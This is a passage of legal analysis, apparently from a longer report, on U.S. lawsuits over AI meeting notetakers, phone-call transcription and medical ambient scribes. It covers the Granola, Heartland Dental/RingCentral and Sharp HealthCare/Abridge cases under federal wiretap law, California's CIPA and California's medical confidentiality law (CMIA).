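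## A notetaker that other participants cannot see: Chamberlain v. Granola

Unlike Otter's notetaker, which appears in the list of attendees, Granola's runs on the user's computer, and nobody else in the meeting sees it unless the user has switched on a notice. Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident who never used Granola, sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California on July 30, 2026. She says the software captured her conversations in video meetings because another participant was running it. If so, Granola will have trouble arguing that she consented. But under federal law, the Granola user's consent is normally enough, and Chamberlain is relying on a California statute even though she lives in Florida.

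Granola had not yet responded on the merits when the law firm Barnes & Thornburg discussed the case on August 12 in *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). The best evidence of Granola's likely defence is in its help pages, its marketing and an interview with its chief executive, Chris Pedregal.

### How Granola captures a meeting

According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*, Granola's software captures the sound the user's computer plays and the sound its microphone picks up, so it works with practically any internet calling application. It can also transcribe people talking in the same room. The audio allegedly goes straight to a transcription company acting as Granola's agent, which produces a transcript during the meeting.

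Granola can label speakers with their display names from the meeting platform, or guess from context who is talking. Chamberlain does not allege that Granola makes voiceprints, and none of her seven claims is under a biometric privacy law.

Granola emphasises that it keeps no audio. Its *Getting consent* says that the desktop software transcribes in real time without storing audio, and that the phone version caches audio temporarily and deletes it after transcription. The company is less careful in an undated copy of its transparency page, which says that "once the note is generated, the source recording is gone". Chamberlain's lawyers could quote that as an admission that a recording existed for a while.

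Even if Granola never stored any audio, it would have only a partial defence, because section 631 does not require a recording and section 632 covers eavesdropping as well as recording. Deleting the audio reduces the harm from a leak and prevents participants' voices from being replayed, but the transcript still contains what they said.

Chamberlain relies heavily on Granola's marketing. She quotes the company as telling customers on its website, "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to PPC Land, Granola also argues on the site that visible bots change how people behave, particularly in client conversations and interviews. Another Granola page, *More than just a standard notetaker*, lists the absence of meeting notifications among the product's advantages.

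In Platformer's *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss*, Pedregal gave a different reason for the design. He said Granola wanted a tool that would work in any meeting, whether on Zoom, in a Slack huddle or in person, and that this required using the computer's own audio. He also disliked bots, but said hiding the software was not the goal. Both accounts could be true, since a company can choose a design for compatibility and then advertise its invisibility. The reason doesn't affect whether Chamberlain consented, but it could matter to her federal claim, which depends on Granola's purpose.

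### Notices that the user has to switch on

Chamberlain concedes that Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark, but calls them insufficient because the software can run with neither.

According to Granola, an individual user has to install a browser extension to send the chat message in a Google Meet call. The watermark requires the user to install a virtual camera and select it in the meeting software. Granola's *Automatic consent messaging* says that customers "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". An older version of the company's consent page strongly recommended that users always ask before transcribing, even where the law did not require it.

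Pedregal acknowledged that the design puts "the onus on the user to tell others". He blamed the meeting platforms, which he said give outside companies no way to ask everyone in a call for consent because they are promoting their own notetakers. His complaint has some merit. In May 2026, Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) announced that administrators could make the company's own Meet notetaker wait until participants had actively agreed. Google left that feature off by default too.

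But Granola could do more without the platforms' help. It already lets administrators on its Enterprise plan enforce the notices for everyone in their organisation, according to its *Turn on transparency features for your team (Admin Guide)*. It could presumably refuse to transcribe a video call on any plan until the user had set up the chat message. That would make the product more awkward to install and weaken the selling point Chamberlain quotes.

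The notices may not establish consent even when they are on. Granola posts the chat message only after transcription has started and another participant has joined, so the software may already have captured some of that person's words. People who have dialled in by phone cannot see the watermark on the user's video, and neither notice works for an in-person conversation. The sample message in the admin guide says that Granola is transcribing the call and links to a list of who is using it, but does not mention training. Someone who reads it and keeps talking has a weak complaint about the transcription but a better one about what Granola later does with the transcript.

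Chamberlain also contrasts Granola with competing notetakers, which she says visibly join meetings, announce themselves or let participants remove them, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The comparison helps her section 632 claim, which depends on whether she reasonably expected that nobody was recording. People who are used to seeing a bot when a notetaker is running may reasonably assume that no notetaker is running when they don't see one.

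That expectation could change. Pedregal predicted that people in work meetings will eventually assume they are being transcribed unless they ask not to be. If that becomes the norm, fewer meetings will count as confidential under *Flanagan*, even if nobody has agreed to be transcribed. Section 631 would still require consent, though a defendant could argue that people who know the norm and keep talking have consented.

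### A class of people who never used the product

Chamberlain proposes a nationwide class of people whose communications Granola captured, along with a California subclass. Saladrigas and colleagues call this a novel theory because she was only an unwitting participant in a meeting that someone else's software recorded. That may overstate the novelty, since the callers in *Ambriz* were not Google's customers, and Brewer had no Otter account when he sued a year before Chamberlain.

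The newer feature of this case is that Chamberlain had no way of noticing the notetaker. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg argues that Granola's design removes the defence that a participant had constructive notice (enough warning that the law treats her as having known) or a chance to object or leave. The firm wrote this the day before Judge Lee let the main claims against Otter go forward, and predicted that a loss for Otter would be a very bad sign for Granola.

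Granola says it trains only on de-identified data. Users can opt out of training in their account settings, which Chamberlain cannot access. Opening her own account would presumably not help, because the setting would apply to her own use of Granola, not to the account of whoever recorded her.

An account holder who can opt out may have little reason to, since much of the material belongs to other people. On the Business plan, each user must opt out separately, according to PPC Land's account of the complaint. Opting out applies only to future training. Granola's privacy policy of July 24, 2026, allegedly says that removing data from its AI systems would mean rebuilding the model or database from scratch, so a participant who learns about the transcript a month later may be too late to have her data removed, even if the user agrees to help.

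Plaintiffs who were never a company's customers can usually avoid the arbitration clauses and class-action waivers that companies often put in their terms of service, because they never accepted those terms. But a class of non-customers is harder to identify. Granola has a list of its users but may have no reliable list of everyone they talked to. Display names and calendar invitations would help, but some display names give only a first name or the name of a conference room.

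The members' claims may also differ. Granola says in *Models & training* that it opts Enterprise customers out of training by default. Someone recorded by an Enterprise user would therefore have a weaker argument that Granola was acting for itself, at least under the extension test. Under the capability test, Chamberlain could point out that Granola trains on other customers' meetings and so has the technology. She may not know which plan the person who recorded her was using.

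She may also need to say more about her own conversations. Saladrigas and colleagues say the complaint concerns her "Microsoft Teams and/or Zoom communications". If the complaint gives no more detail than that, Granola can ask the judge to dismiss her privacy tort claim for the same reason most of the Otter plaintiffs lost theirs.

PPC Land reports that Chamberlain says the nationwide class probably includes millions of people. Even a fraction of that number in California would seriously threaten the company. At CIPA's $5,000 per violation, 300,000 violations would total $1.5 billion, which is about what investors valued Granola at in March 2026.

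### Whether Granola or its user does the intercepting

Granola could argue that it intercepted nothing and, like Google, only supplied the equivalent of a tape recorder. A meeting participant started the software on their own computer to make a record of what they were entitled to hear.

The comparison to a tape recorder works only if the words stay with the user. In one copy of its transparency page, Granola says the software runs "locally on your device", and in another it says the software "works in the background". Chamberlain alleges that the audio leaves the computer for a transcription company working for Granola. If she is right, Granola, unlike the maker of a tape recorder, received the conversation through its agent during the meeting. If transcription happened entirely on the user's laptop and nothing was sent back to Granola, the company would have a strong defence.

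The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court outside California, considered a similar arrangement in *Luis v. Zang* (2016). A husband had installed monitoring software on his wife's computer and used it to read her messages with another man, who sued the software's maker. The court let the man's wiretap claim proceed, even though the husband had installed the software, because it allegedly copied messages as they arrived and sent them to the maker's own servers. The case supports Chamberlain's argument that Granola intercepted the meeting, but it does not help her overcome the Granola user's consent, because neither person in the *Luis* conversation had consented.

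Granola might also argue that it captures speech too late to be intercepting it, because a participant's words have already arrived by the time the listener's computer plays them. *Ribas* largely defeats this argument under CIPA, which also covers messages as someone receives them in California. The federal statute has no such wording, but the Sixth Circuit accepted nearly simultaneous copying. It would be odd if a company could avoid wiretap law by collecting each sentence a fraction of a second after it reached the listener.

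According to the complaint, users can also create a link that lets anyone holding it read a note and ask a chatbot about the discussion. A summary posted to Slack allegedly stays visible there after the user makes the original note private. These features increase the possible harm, but they add little to the wiretapping claim, because sharing a link is close to the second-hand repetition that the *Ribas* justices distinguished from eavesdropping.

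### The federal exception for crimes and torts

Because the Granola user consented, Chamberlain's federal claim, like the Otter plaintiffs' claim, depends on the exception for communications intercepted "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act", which can be a violation of state law. According to Bleicher and Landis, she argues that Granola's violations of CIPA and other laws meet this condition, and that the company therefore cannot rely on its customer's consent.

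This argument fits poorly with the word "purpose". CIPA makes the interception itself unlawful, so Granola's alleged purpose in intercepting the meeting would be to intercept it. Barnes & Thornburg expect the claim to struggle because the torts Chamberlain alleges are "essentially the recording".

The appellate rulings mostly favour Granola. In *Sussman*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that ABC's hidden-camera taping might have been a tort under state law, but rejected the federal claim for lack of evidence that ABC intended a further wrong. In an unpublished 2022 decision, the same court applied this rule to activists who had secretly recorded Planned Parenthood staff. It overturned the jury's verdict on the federal wiretap claim because the unlawful purpose had to be separate from the recording. In *Caro v. Weintraub* (2010), a case about a family conversation recorded on an iPhone, the Second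 Circuit held that intrusion upon seclusion, which is also Chamberlain's first claim, does not satisfy the exception if the recording is the intrusion.

Some trial judges have been more receptive when a company did something further with the data. In *Brown v. Google* (2021), people who browsed in Chrome's private mode alleged that Google collected their browsing data and added it to profiles it already had of them. A judge in the Northern District of California treated building the profiles as a further wrong and let the federal claim proceed. Judge Lee accepted the theory in the Otter case, also at the pleading stage, and that ruling is the most useful for Chamberlain because Otter's product is so similar to Granola's.

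Chamberlain's best equivalent to Google's profiles is the AI training, which happens after the capture and is not needed to produce a user's notes. But she still has to identify a law that the training breaks. The third clause of section 631 forbids using information from an unlawful interception. That use is a separate act from the interception, but it is unlawful only if the interception was. California's computer-access statute fits badly because Granola's software ran on a machine whose owner had installed it. Google allegedly connected what it collected to particular people, while Granola says it removes identities before training. This makes it harder to call the training a new invasion of anyone's privacy.

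Like Otter, Granola can also argue that it was trying to make money. In *In re DoubleClick* (2001), a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim against an online advertising company because its purpose was to earn money from a service, not to commit torts. This argument has limits, because a blackmailer also records people for money. A profit motive should not excuse a company that planned an act it knew to be wrongful. But it is difficult to show that Granola had such a plan, because it told its customers about the training and let them turn it off. The line about people not knowing the software is there is good evidence that Granola expected secrecy, but weaker evidence that it intended some further wrong.

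Given the Otter ruling, Chamberlain has a reasonable chance of getting this claim past a motion to dismiss, but it looks much less secure on appeal. If she lost it, her case could still stay in federal court, because she also relies on the Class Action Fairness Act and alleges that more than $5 million is at stake. But her nationwide class would then depend on state law.

### A Florida plaintiff and California law

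The main California precedent on calls across state lines is *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Employees at the brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia requires only one party's consent. The California Supreme Court held that California's stricter rule applied, because ignoring it would seriously weaken the state's protection of its residents, while following it would require little more than a warning at the start of each call. The justices refused to award damages for past recordings, since the company might reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

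*Kearney* helps the California subclass. If a Granola user in Georgia transcribes a meeting with someone in Los Angeles, Granola cannot assume that Georgia's rule protects it. The justices' reason for withholding damages is also much weaker now, because companies have had twenty years' notice of the decision.

Chamberlain's situation is the reverse, since she was presumably speaking from Florida. The preamble to CIPA refers to protecting the people of California, but some judges have let nonresidents sue California companies under the statute. In *Valentine v. NebuAd* (2011), a judge in the Northern District allowed CIPA claims by people from other states whose web browsing a California company had allegedly monitored.

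Granola's connection to California is less clear than NebuAd's. The defendants are a Delaware corporation and a British company that develops software. PPC Land reports that Chamberlain points to a San Francisco office, which she calls the hub of Granola's sales and marketing in North America, and to the company's events and billboards in the city. Those facts show that Granola sells its product in California, but not that it captured her words or trained a model on them in the state. The connection would be stronger if the person who recorded her was in California, since section 631 covers messages received there.

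Florida also requires all parties to consent and lets people sue over violations, which makes it harder to argue that Chamberlain needs California's statute. But Florida's fixed damages are much lower, generally $100 for each day of violation or $1,000, whichever is higher. PPC Land and Barnes & Thornburg list seven claims, none of them under the Florida statute.

The nationwide class is a bigger problem. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected a nationwide class of car buyers under California consumer law because other states had an interest in applying their own laws to purchases made there. Granola could make the same argument about meetings, and it would be especially strong for people in states that require only one party's consent. Customers can sometimes avoid this problem because a company's terms of service specify California law for everyone, but Chamberlain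 never accepted Granola's terms.

Her lawyers could fix part of this by adding a plaintiff who lives in California. Chamberlain may not be able to represent the California subclass if its members must live in the state or have been there during the meeting. A Californian could bring the CIPA claims without relying on *Valentine*, but would first have to find out that someone had used Granola in one of their meetings.

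## AI transcription built into a phone service: Lisota v. Heartland Dental

Unlike Otter and Granola, which transcribe conversations on other companies' systems, RingCentral sells a business phone service with transcription built in. That helped it win one of the clearest defence victories in the AI wiretap cases. Megan Lisota, a dental patient, sued RingCentral and its client Heartland Dental under the federal Wiretap Act over AI analysis of her calls. Judge Lindsay Jenkins, of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, dismissed the claim in January 2026 and again in July, after Lisota had amended it. The judge relied on an exception for communication companies acting in the ordinary course of business. CIPA's exemption for phone companies is different, so the same defence may not work in California.

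### Lisota's calls to her dentist

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), Judge Jenkins took the facts from the complaint. Heartland handles administrative work for dental clinics and runs a call centre for after-hours and overflow calls. It moved the clinics onto a single internet phone system that RingCentral administers. RingCentral's software allegedly transcribes calls as people talk, summarises them and analyses callers' tone for signs of emotional state. Heartland uses the results to sort callers and spot missed chances to book appointments. One of its executives said staff typically get back to those patients within ten minutes.

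Lisota phoned a Tru Family Dental clinic several times over two years, gave her name and asked about appointments. She says she did not know that RingCentral was analysing the calls. She sued only under the federal statute and proposed a nationwide class. Heartland is affiliated with more than 1,700 practices, according to Busch in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

The companies first argued that Lisota lacked standing. Judge Jenkins disagreed because secret listening closely resembles intrusion upon seclusion. She rejected a second comparison, to publicising someone's private life, because Lisota had not alleged that RingCentral shared anything, except perhaps transcripts with the people who received the calls. On that point she compared RingCentral to a company that prints and posts letters for someone else. The comparison fits the question of publicity but understates what the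 software does, because it also assesses the mood of the people on the call.

### How the ordinary-course exception works

The exception is part of the federal statute's definition of a "device". Under the statute, to "intercept" a communication is to acquire its contents using an "electronic, mechanical, or other device", and the text published by GovInfo excludes some telephone equipment from that term. One exclusion covers phones that a subscriber uses in the ordinary course of its business, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1047*. Appeals courts disagree about how it applies to extension phones. RingCentral relied on the next exclusion, section 2510(5)(a)(ii), which covers equipment that a provider of a communication service uses in the ordinary course of its own business.

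If that exclusion applies, the provider has not used a "device" and so has not intercepted anything, and its client cannot be liable for procuring an interception. Nobody has to consent. The exception for crimes and torts, which Chamberlain relies on against Granola, does not help the plaintiff because it limits only the one-party consent defence.

Federal judges have read "ordinary course of business" in two ways. The broad reading covers anything a provider does to further its legitimate business purposes. The narrow reading requires some connection between the need for the interception and the provider's ability to offer its service. Lisota argued for the narrow reading and said nobody needs AI analysis or training to make or receive a phone call.

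Judge Jenkins held that the exception applied on either reading. The narrow reading required her to decide what RingCentral's service was, and she relied on the marketing that Lisota had quoted. RingCentral called its product an "AI-powered business communications platform" and advertised live transcription, call summaries and analysis of callers' sentiment. She concluded that the company could not provide that service without listening to calls and analysing them in real time.

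Lisota objected that a defendant must prove an exception and that she did not have to disprove it in her complaint. Judge Jenkins replied that courts routinely apply exceptions when the complaint itself supports them. Plaintiffs in California quote vendors' marketing to show that the vendors can use calls for their own purposes, but in this case the marketing Lisota quoted gave RingCentral its defence.

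### Advertising, appointments and training

Lisota cited three cases in which judges had refused to apply the exception. In *Campbell v. Facebook* (2014), Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages for advertising. The other two, from 2013 and 2016, concerned Google's use of Gmail messages to target advertisements. Judge Jenkins thought these cases were different because a company can deliver email without building advertising profiles from it, whereas RingCentral's clients were buying the analysis itself.

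In the 2016 case *Matera v. Google*, Google had argued that targeted advertising paid for Gmail. Judge Jenkins considered funding a service to be more clearly separate from the service itself than maintaining or improving it, because money can pay for anything.

Her distinction makes sense for the features that Heartland bought. Lisota called winning more appointments a separate business aim, but the judge answered that flagging missed appointments was part of how the phone service worked, and that the aim was Heartland's anyway.

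The distinction is less convincing for training. Lisota argued that RingCentral used patients' calls to refine algorithms in "various, distinct, products and services for other customers". Judge Jenkins called this at least "incidental" to the phone service, citing an allegation that RingCentral processes data for purposes that include improving its services. But a company can use improvements to a general speech model elsewhere nearly as easily as it can use money. Lisota's allegation is also fairly close to one the judge stressed in the 2013 Gmail case, that Google used emails in services unrelated to email or the particular user.

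Judge Jenkins said that Lisota had not plausibly alleged a use distinct from the communication service, which leaves some room for a stronger claim. If RingCentral trained a model on patients' calls and licensed it to companies that did not use its phones, it would be much harder to call the training incidental.

In *Taylor*, by contrast, using calls "to improve its own product", as Squire Patton Boggs quote the ruling, counted against ConverseNow under CIPA.

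### Whether a company can define its own exception

The obvious objection is that the ruling relies too heavily on RingCentral's marketing. If the advertised service defines the business, a phone company could advertise a "personalised offers platform" that listened for mentions of toothache and texted callers a coupon for painkillers. That listening would also count as the ordinary course of business, and the narrow reading would hardly limit anything. Google might have avoided the Gmail rulings by describing Gmail as a personalised advertising service that included email.

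RingCentral's marketing also does not warn callers, because it is aimed at businesses buying phone systems. Greg Goldberg, general counsel of BTA, a trade association, wrote that RingCentral was not eavesdropping surreptitiously because it had been open about its AI data collection and had made it a selling point. Lisota says she knew nothing about the data collection, and the exception does not require her to have known.

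The best reply is that Congress referred to the provider's *business*, which can include more than carrying sound from one phone to another. Voicemail, for example, has to record what a caller says. If clinics pay a provider for transcripts, it is doing what they hired it to do when it produces them. It would be strange to hold the provider liable for its product's main feature just because older phones could work without it.

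The January opinion did not address another textual argument. The exception covers only a "telephone or telegraph instrument, equipment or facility, or any component thereof", words that Judge Jenkins left out when she quoted it. A plaintiff could argue that a speech model serving many products is not telephone equipment. RingCentral could answer that software built into its phone system is a component of that system. This seems right for live transcription, but less clearly so for a model that the company also uses elsewhere.

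A sensible limit would depend on what the client bought and used rather than how the provider advertised itself. Transcripts and callback lists would easily fall within it. The provider would have to better justify training that mainly benefited other products.

### The second dismissal

The January dismissal was without prejudice, so Lisota could try again. The National Law Review's *When AI Answers the Phone* (2026) describes the amended complaint she filed on February 3. In it, she alleged that the AI tools were a separate, optional product, and that RingCentral trained its own models on patients' calls, beyond what it needed to serve its customers. She also added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion.

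Calling the AI optional was a good response to the narrow reading, because if a clinic can buy the phone service without AI, the service works without the interception. RingCentral could reply that an optional feature is still part of its ordinary business, as call waiting was for older phone companies.

Judge Jenkins dismissed the case again on July 24. In April, Goldberg had written that many analysts expected the amended complaint to survive because of its training allegation, which he called a "potential bombshell", but the judge had already considered training in January. Lisota objected that the defendants wanted to destroy any limiting principle. Busch quotes the judge's reply that "the facts here fall well within the one that plainly exists".

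This time the judge dismissed the suit with prejudice because Lisota had already had a chance to amend her complaint, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. She cannot file the same claim again, although a plaintiff can appeal such a ruling. The July decision is more useful to vendors than the January one because Lisota had rewritten her complaint to avoid the exception and still lost. But the same trial judge made both decisions, and other judges do not have to follow them.

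### Who answered the phone

Heartland also argued that it was a party to the calls and could consent to RingCentral's analysis. Lisota replied that she had meant to call her dental clinic, not the company behind it. Judge Jenkins said that her intention would not matter if Heartland's staff answered, because under federal law a person who takes part in a call is a party to it even if the caller meant to reach someone else. That rule would have helped ConverseNow in *Taylor*.

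If the clinic's own staff answered, the defence would have depended on whether the clinic had consented. The clinic had contracted with Heartland, which had contracted with RingCentral, but neither side had explained whether Heartland had authority to consent for the clinic. Judge Jenkins did not decide that question, or whether RingCentral was itself a party to the call because its technology carried it. Courts disagree on the latter argument.

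### Providers and add-on tools

The exception covers only companies that provide a communication service, and Lisota accepted that RingCentral does. Otter's bot and Granola's desktop software mostly listen to conversations carried by Zoom, Google or Microsoft, so their makers would find it harder to claim to be providers.

Businesses that merely use such a service may not qualify either. Manatt's *Federal Wiretap Act* describes an Illinois ruling that a hospital was not a provider because it only licensed its software. Heartland avoided that problem because it was accused of procuring an interception by RingCentral, which was exempt.

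Three weeks later, Judge Lee let the federal claim against Otter proceed, Baird Holm reported. That decision is compatible with *Lisota* because the dispute in the Otter case was over the account holder's consent, and RingCentral did not need anyone's consent.

This favors companies that run the phone line over companies that add AI to it. The advantage has some basis in the statute, since providers need access to communications to do their work. The caller's privacy does much less to justify it, because RingCentral and an add-on tool could produce the same transcript of the same call.

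### California's exemption for phone companies

Defence lawyers writing on LexBlog suggested that the January ruling might provide a "powerful defense" to state claims as well as federal ones. In California, that depends on CIPA's own exemptions, because the federal exception does not override CIPA. In *Tavernetti v. Superior Court* (1978), the California Supreme Court repeated its earlier holding that Congress had not meant to take over the whole field of electronic surveillance law.

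In *Ambriz*, Google used an exemption in section 631 of the California Penal Code that covers what phone companies and their agents do to run the companies' services. FindLaw reproduces a matching exemption in section 632.7. These provisions named only public utilities until California's *SB 1272* (2022) added telephone companies.

RingCentral was the source of that bill, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1272* (2022). The company and its allies told legislators that the law needed to cover modern services such as internet calling. RingCentral therefore has a good argument that it counts as a telephone company under CIPA.

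RingCentral would still have to show that its AI analysis was part of operating its phone service. Under Judge Lin's reading of the exemption in *Ambriz*, the analysis would not have to be necessary to that service. Her reading is more generous to companies than the narrow reading of the federal exception. But Google was helping Verizon serve Verizon's own customers, while RingCentral's analysis helps dentists book appointments, so RingCentral would have to argue, as it did in Illinois, that the analysis *is* its phone service.

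Plaintiffs have a reasonable answer in the history of the 2022 bill. Its supporters assured legislators that it would not change the consent requirement "in any way", and argued that there is no eavesdropping "if no one is listening". Legislators could well have thought they were protecting companies that carried calls, not companies that analysed callers' emotions. The court in *Tavernetti* also found that a telephone company employee had violated section 631, which shows that the exemption has limits. But a judge who starts from the plain text, as Judge Lin did, may give the supporters' assurances little weight.

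Most AI vendors don't run a phone service, so they would need a phone company as a client to qualify for the exemption. Google lost that protection once the *Ambriz* suit covered calls to other businesses, and ZwillGen does not include the exemption in its list of section 631 defences from the 2025 ruling.

Having a phone company as a client may not be enough for a vendor to qualify for the exemption. In *Valencia*, Invoca allegedly recorded calls from AT&T customers, according to *Software Provider Can't Shake Suit Over AT&T Call Recordings* (Grande, 2025), and that claim went forward. But Farley and Saladrigas do not mention the exemption in their account of the ruling, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a judge would apply Judge Lin's reasoning to another vendor.

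A pending complaint, *Terrill v. Dialpad, Inc.* (2025), could raise the issue more directly. A California man alleges that Dialpad secretly received his call to T-Mobile. Dialpad could argue that it was T-Mobile's agent. It also sells internet phone service, so it might claim to be a telephone company itself.

Companies with internet phone systems may have another defence under section 632.7. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), the court in *Guerra v. Papa John's* held that the section did not apply because a computer running internet calling software was not a "landline telephone". The ruling makes a similar objection by SoundHound more plausible than the California Supreme Court's broad language in *LoanMe* suggests. This defence does not defeat claims under sections 631 and 632.

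### What plaintiffs give up by avoiding federal law

Farley and Saladrigas predicted after the January ruling that future suits might cluster in places where plaintiffs can use a state wiretap law such as CIPA. The second dismissal gives plaintiffs more reason to use one. A CIPA claim avoids the federal exception, and an allegation about training usually helps the plaintiff under the capability test.

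Plaintiffs who leave out a federal claim may have to give up a nationwide class, as in Chamberlain's case. For those who want one, *Lisota* is a reason to bring the federal claim against a company whose AI listens to calls on someone else's phone system.

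## AI notetakers in the doctor's office: Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo alleges that a doctor at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego recorded him in the exam room in July 2025, and that his medical chart then falsely stated that he had agreed to it. He filed a proposed class action against Sharp in San Diego Superior Court that November. RingCentral escaped liability for analysing a dental patient's calls because it ran the phone service that carried them, but a clinic whose doctor records a patient in the exam room can't use that defence.

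His case is in one respect simpler than most suits against AI vendors, because the doctor was clearly a party to the conversation. The claim therefore rests on section 632, which applies to participants too. The main question is whether anyone asked Saucedo for consent.

### Saucedo's visit

Sharp uses software from Abridge, a Pittsburgh company that makes what the industry calls an ambient scribe. An app on the clinician's phone records the visit and sends the audio to Abridge's servers, where software transcribes it and drafts a medical note. The doctor is supposed to review and correct the draft before it goes into the chart. In April 2025, Abridge announced that Sharp was adopting the tool across the organisation to produce "comprehensive, compliant, and billable documentation" (Abridge, 2025).

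Saucedo had gone to the clinic for a routine physical. According to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, he alleges that nobody told him about the recording or asked for his consent. He found out later from his notes in the patient portal, according to which he had been "advised" of the recording and had "consented".

He then asked Sharp and Abridge to delete the recording and any transcripts. The clinic allegedly apologised and acknowledged recording him, as de Marco reported in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). Staff allegedly told him that Abridge keeps the data for 30 days after a visit and that they could not get it deleted sooner, but they offered to remove or change the note.

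Sharp has not publicly answered these allegations. Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* reports that the company called patient safety and privacy its top priorities and said it could not comment on pending litigation. Saucedo wants damages and a court order against using the tool without proper consent. He also wants Sharp to amend his records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reported that the case was still open in April 2026. No ruling on its merits has emerged since.

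### The consent sentence in the chart

A note that a doctor signs soon after a visit is normally good evidence of what happened, often better than a patient's memory months later. Sharp would want to use the sentence in the chart to show that Saucedo agreed.

His lawyers call the sentence boilerplate. They allege that Sharp knew it had no reliable procedure for informing patients and getting their consent, but used standard wording to state that both had happened. According to de Marco, the suit claims that Abridge inserted the statements automatically. If the same sentence appears whether or not the doctor asked, it is no evidence of what happened at a particular visit. It might also hurt Sharp, because routinely documenting consent suggests that Sharp knew it needed consent.

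The false entry could have been careless rather than dishonest. A clinic might build the sentence into its template as a reminder and rely on doctors to delete it when they hadn't asked for consent. Even then, Sharp would still lack Saucedo's consent.

The recording might show whether the patient agreed to it, if the doctor started the app before asking. If the doctor asked first, the recording would not include the answer, and Abridge allegedly deletes the audio after a month. Patients may also have trouble getting a copy in time. In 2026, a judge in Washington state decided that a patient had no right to the AI recording of her visit, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The judge considered the audio administrative material, like handwritten notes. A patient who sues can demand evidence that an ordinary records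 request would not produce, but only if that evidence still exists.

*Stewart v. Kurien*, another suit in California superior court, includes the same allegation about false notes. Farley and Saladrigas group it with Saucedo's case and list claims under CIPA and the state's medical confidentiality law, as well as claims for intrusion and emotional distress. The second suit suggests that the problem may not be limited to Sharp, although one complaint may have copied the allegation from the other.

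Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each, 100,000 violations would come to $500 million. But the proposed class includes only Californians whom Sharp recorded without consent on or after April 1, 2025, and some doctors will have asked for consent. A court would therefore have to find out what each doctor said to determine who belongs to the class. If every chart contains the word "consented", that boilerplate weakens Sharp's evidence, but it also makes the class harder to identify because the charts cannot show which doctors asked.

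### Why the clinic is the defendant

Saucedo sued Sharp and its affiliated medical groups, whereas plaintiffs in the call-centre and restaurant cases mostly sued the vendor. The choice makes sense because the recording itself is the violation under section 632. The claim against the clinic would be much the same if the doctor had secretly used a cassette recorder, so the dispute over whether a vendor is an extension of its client matters little here.

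Section 631 would fit less well even without the party exemption, because Saucedo and his doctor were talking in person. The audio travels over the internet to Abridge, but the clinic is then sending its own recording.

Confidentiality should also be easier to establish than it was for Eliza Taylor's pizza order. Most patients talking to a doctor behind a closed door expect that nobody is recording. Sharp could argue that this expectation is becoming outdated, since Abridge says more than 200 large health systems use its product. But few patients know which software their clinic has bought, and Saucedo says he learned about the software his clinic used only from his chart.

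Sharp's lawyers might also focus on intent, because section 632 covers only intentional recording. A doctor who presses the record button plainly means to record, but has a somewhat better excuse if they wrongly believed that the front desk had obtained consent. Sharp would find that excuse harder to use if it had never set up a consent procedure for the front desk.

### What medical confidentiality law adds

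Besides the Section 632 claim over making the recording, Saucedo brought a claim over sending it to Abridge. That claim is under California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), which restricts what health care providers can do with patient information.

A later suit, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, sets out the theory in more detail. In April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two California health systems that also use Abridge, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), written by the patients' lawyers at Potter Handy LLP, cites a CMIA rule that a provider may not disclose medical information without the patient's authorisation. According to the complaint, the authorisation must be in writing, identify the recipient, purpose, information covered and duration, and tell patients that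 they can revoke it. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the act also prescribes a font size.

A patient who says "sure, go ahead" has therefore consented to the recording under section 632 but has not given a valid authorisation under the CMIA. If the clinic needed that authorisation, it could defeat the section 632 claim and still lose the CMIA claim.

Sharp may not have needed an authorization. The complaint quotes the rule but cuts it off with an ellipsis just before the words that refer to the act's exceptions. One exception lets a provider share information with a company that does medical data processing or other administrative work for it. That describes turning a conversation into a draft note much better than it describes using the conversation to train a general product. The clinic gets little more from that training than every other customer does.

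The lawyers in *Washington* allege "upon information and belief", meaning they do not yet have direct evidence, that Abridge may use recordings to improve its models. Sisson found statements from 2020 in which Abridge said it trained its models on 10,000 hours of de-identified conversations from consenting patients, but could not establish whether the company now trains on its clients' recordings. Whether the exception applies could depend on this.

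The CMIA allows a patient to recover $1,000 in "nominal damages" from anyone who negligently releases confidential medical information. As with CIPA, the patient does not have to prove actual harm, and can also recover any actual damages. The $1,000 is in addition to other remedies, so a patient who won both claims over a single visit could receive $6,000.

However, patients may not win the $1,000 if nobody actually viewed their records. In *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a thief had stolen a computer containing the records of about four million patients, whose claims would have come to about $4 billion. The California Court of Appeal rejected the claims because nobody had alleged that an unauthorised person actually viewed the records. A clinic could make the same argument if Abridge's software processed a visit and no employee listened. Both Saucedo and the *Washington* plaintiffs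 allege that Abridge's staff *could* review recordings. That allegation can be enough to make a vendor a third party under the capability test, but it may not show a release under the CMIA.

Clinics may have overlooked these state laws because the main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, is more permissive. The HIPAA Journal explains that under HIPAA, a provider does not need patients' consent to use Abridge if it has signed the required contract with the company, and notes that the Sutter suit does not allege a HIPAA violation. Complying with HIPAA concerns how safely a clinic handles the audio, and is not a defense to a claim that the clinic recorded without permission.

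### Suits beyond California

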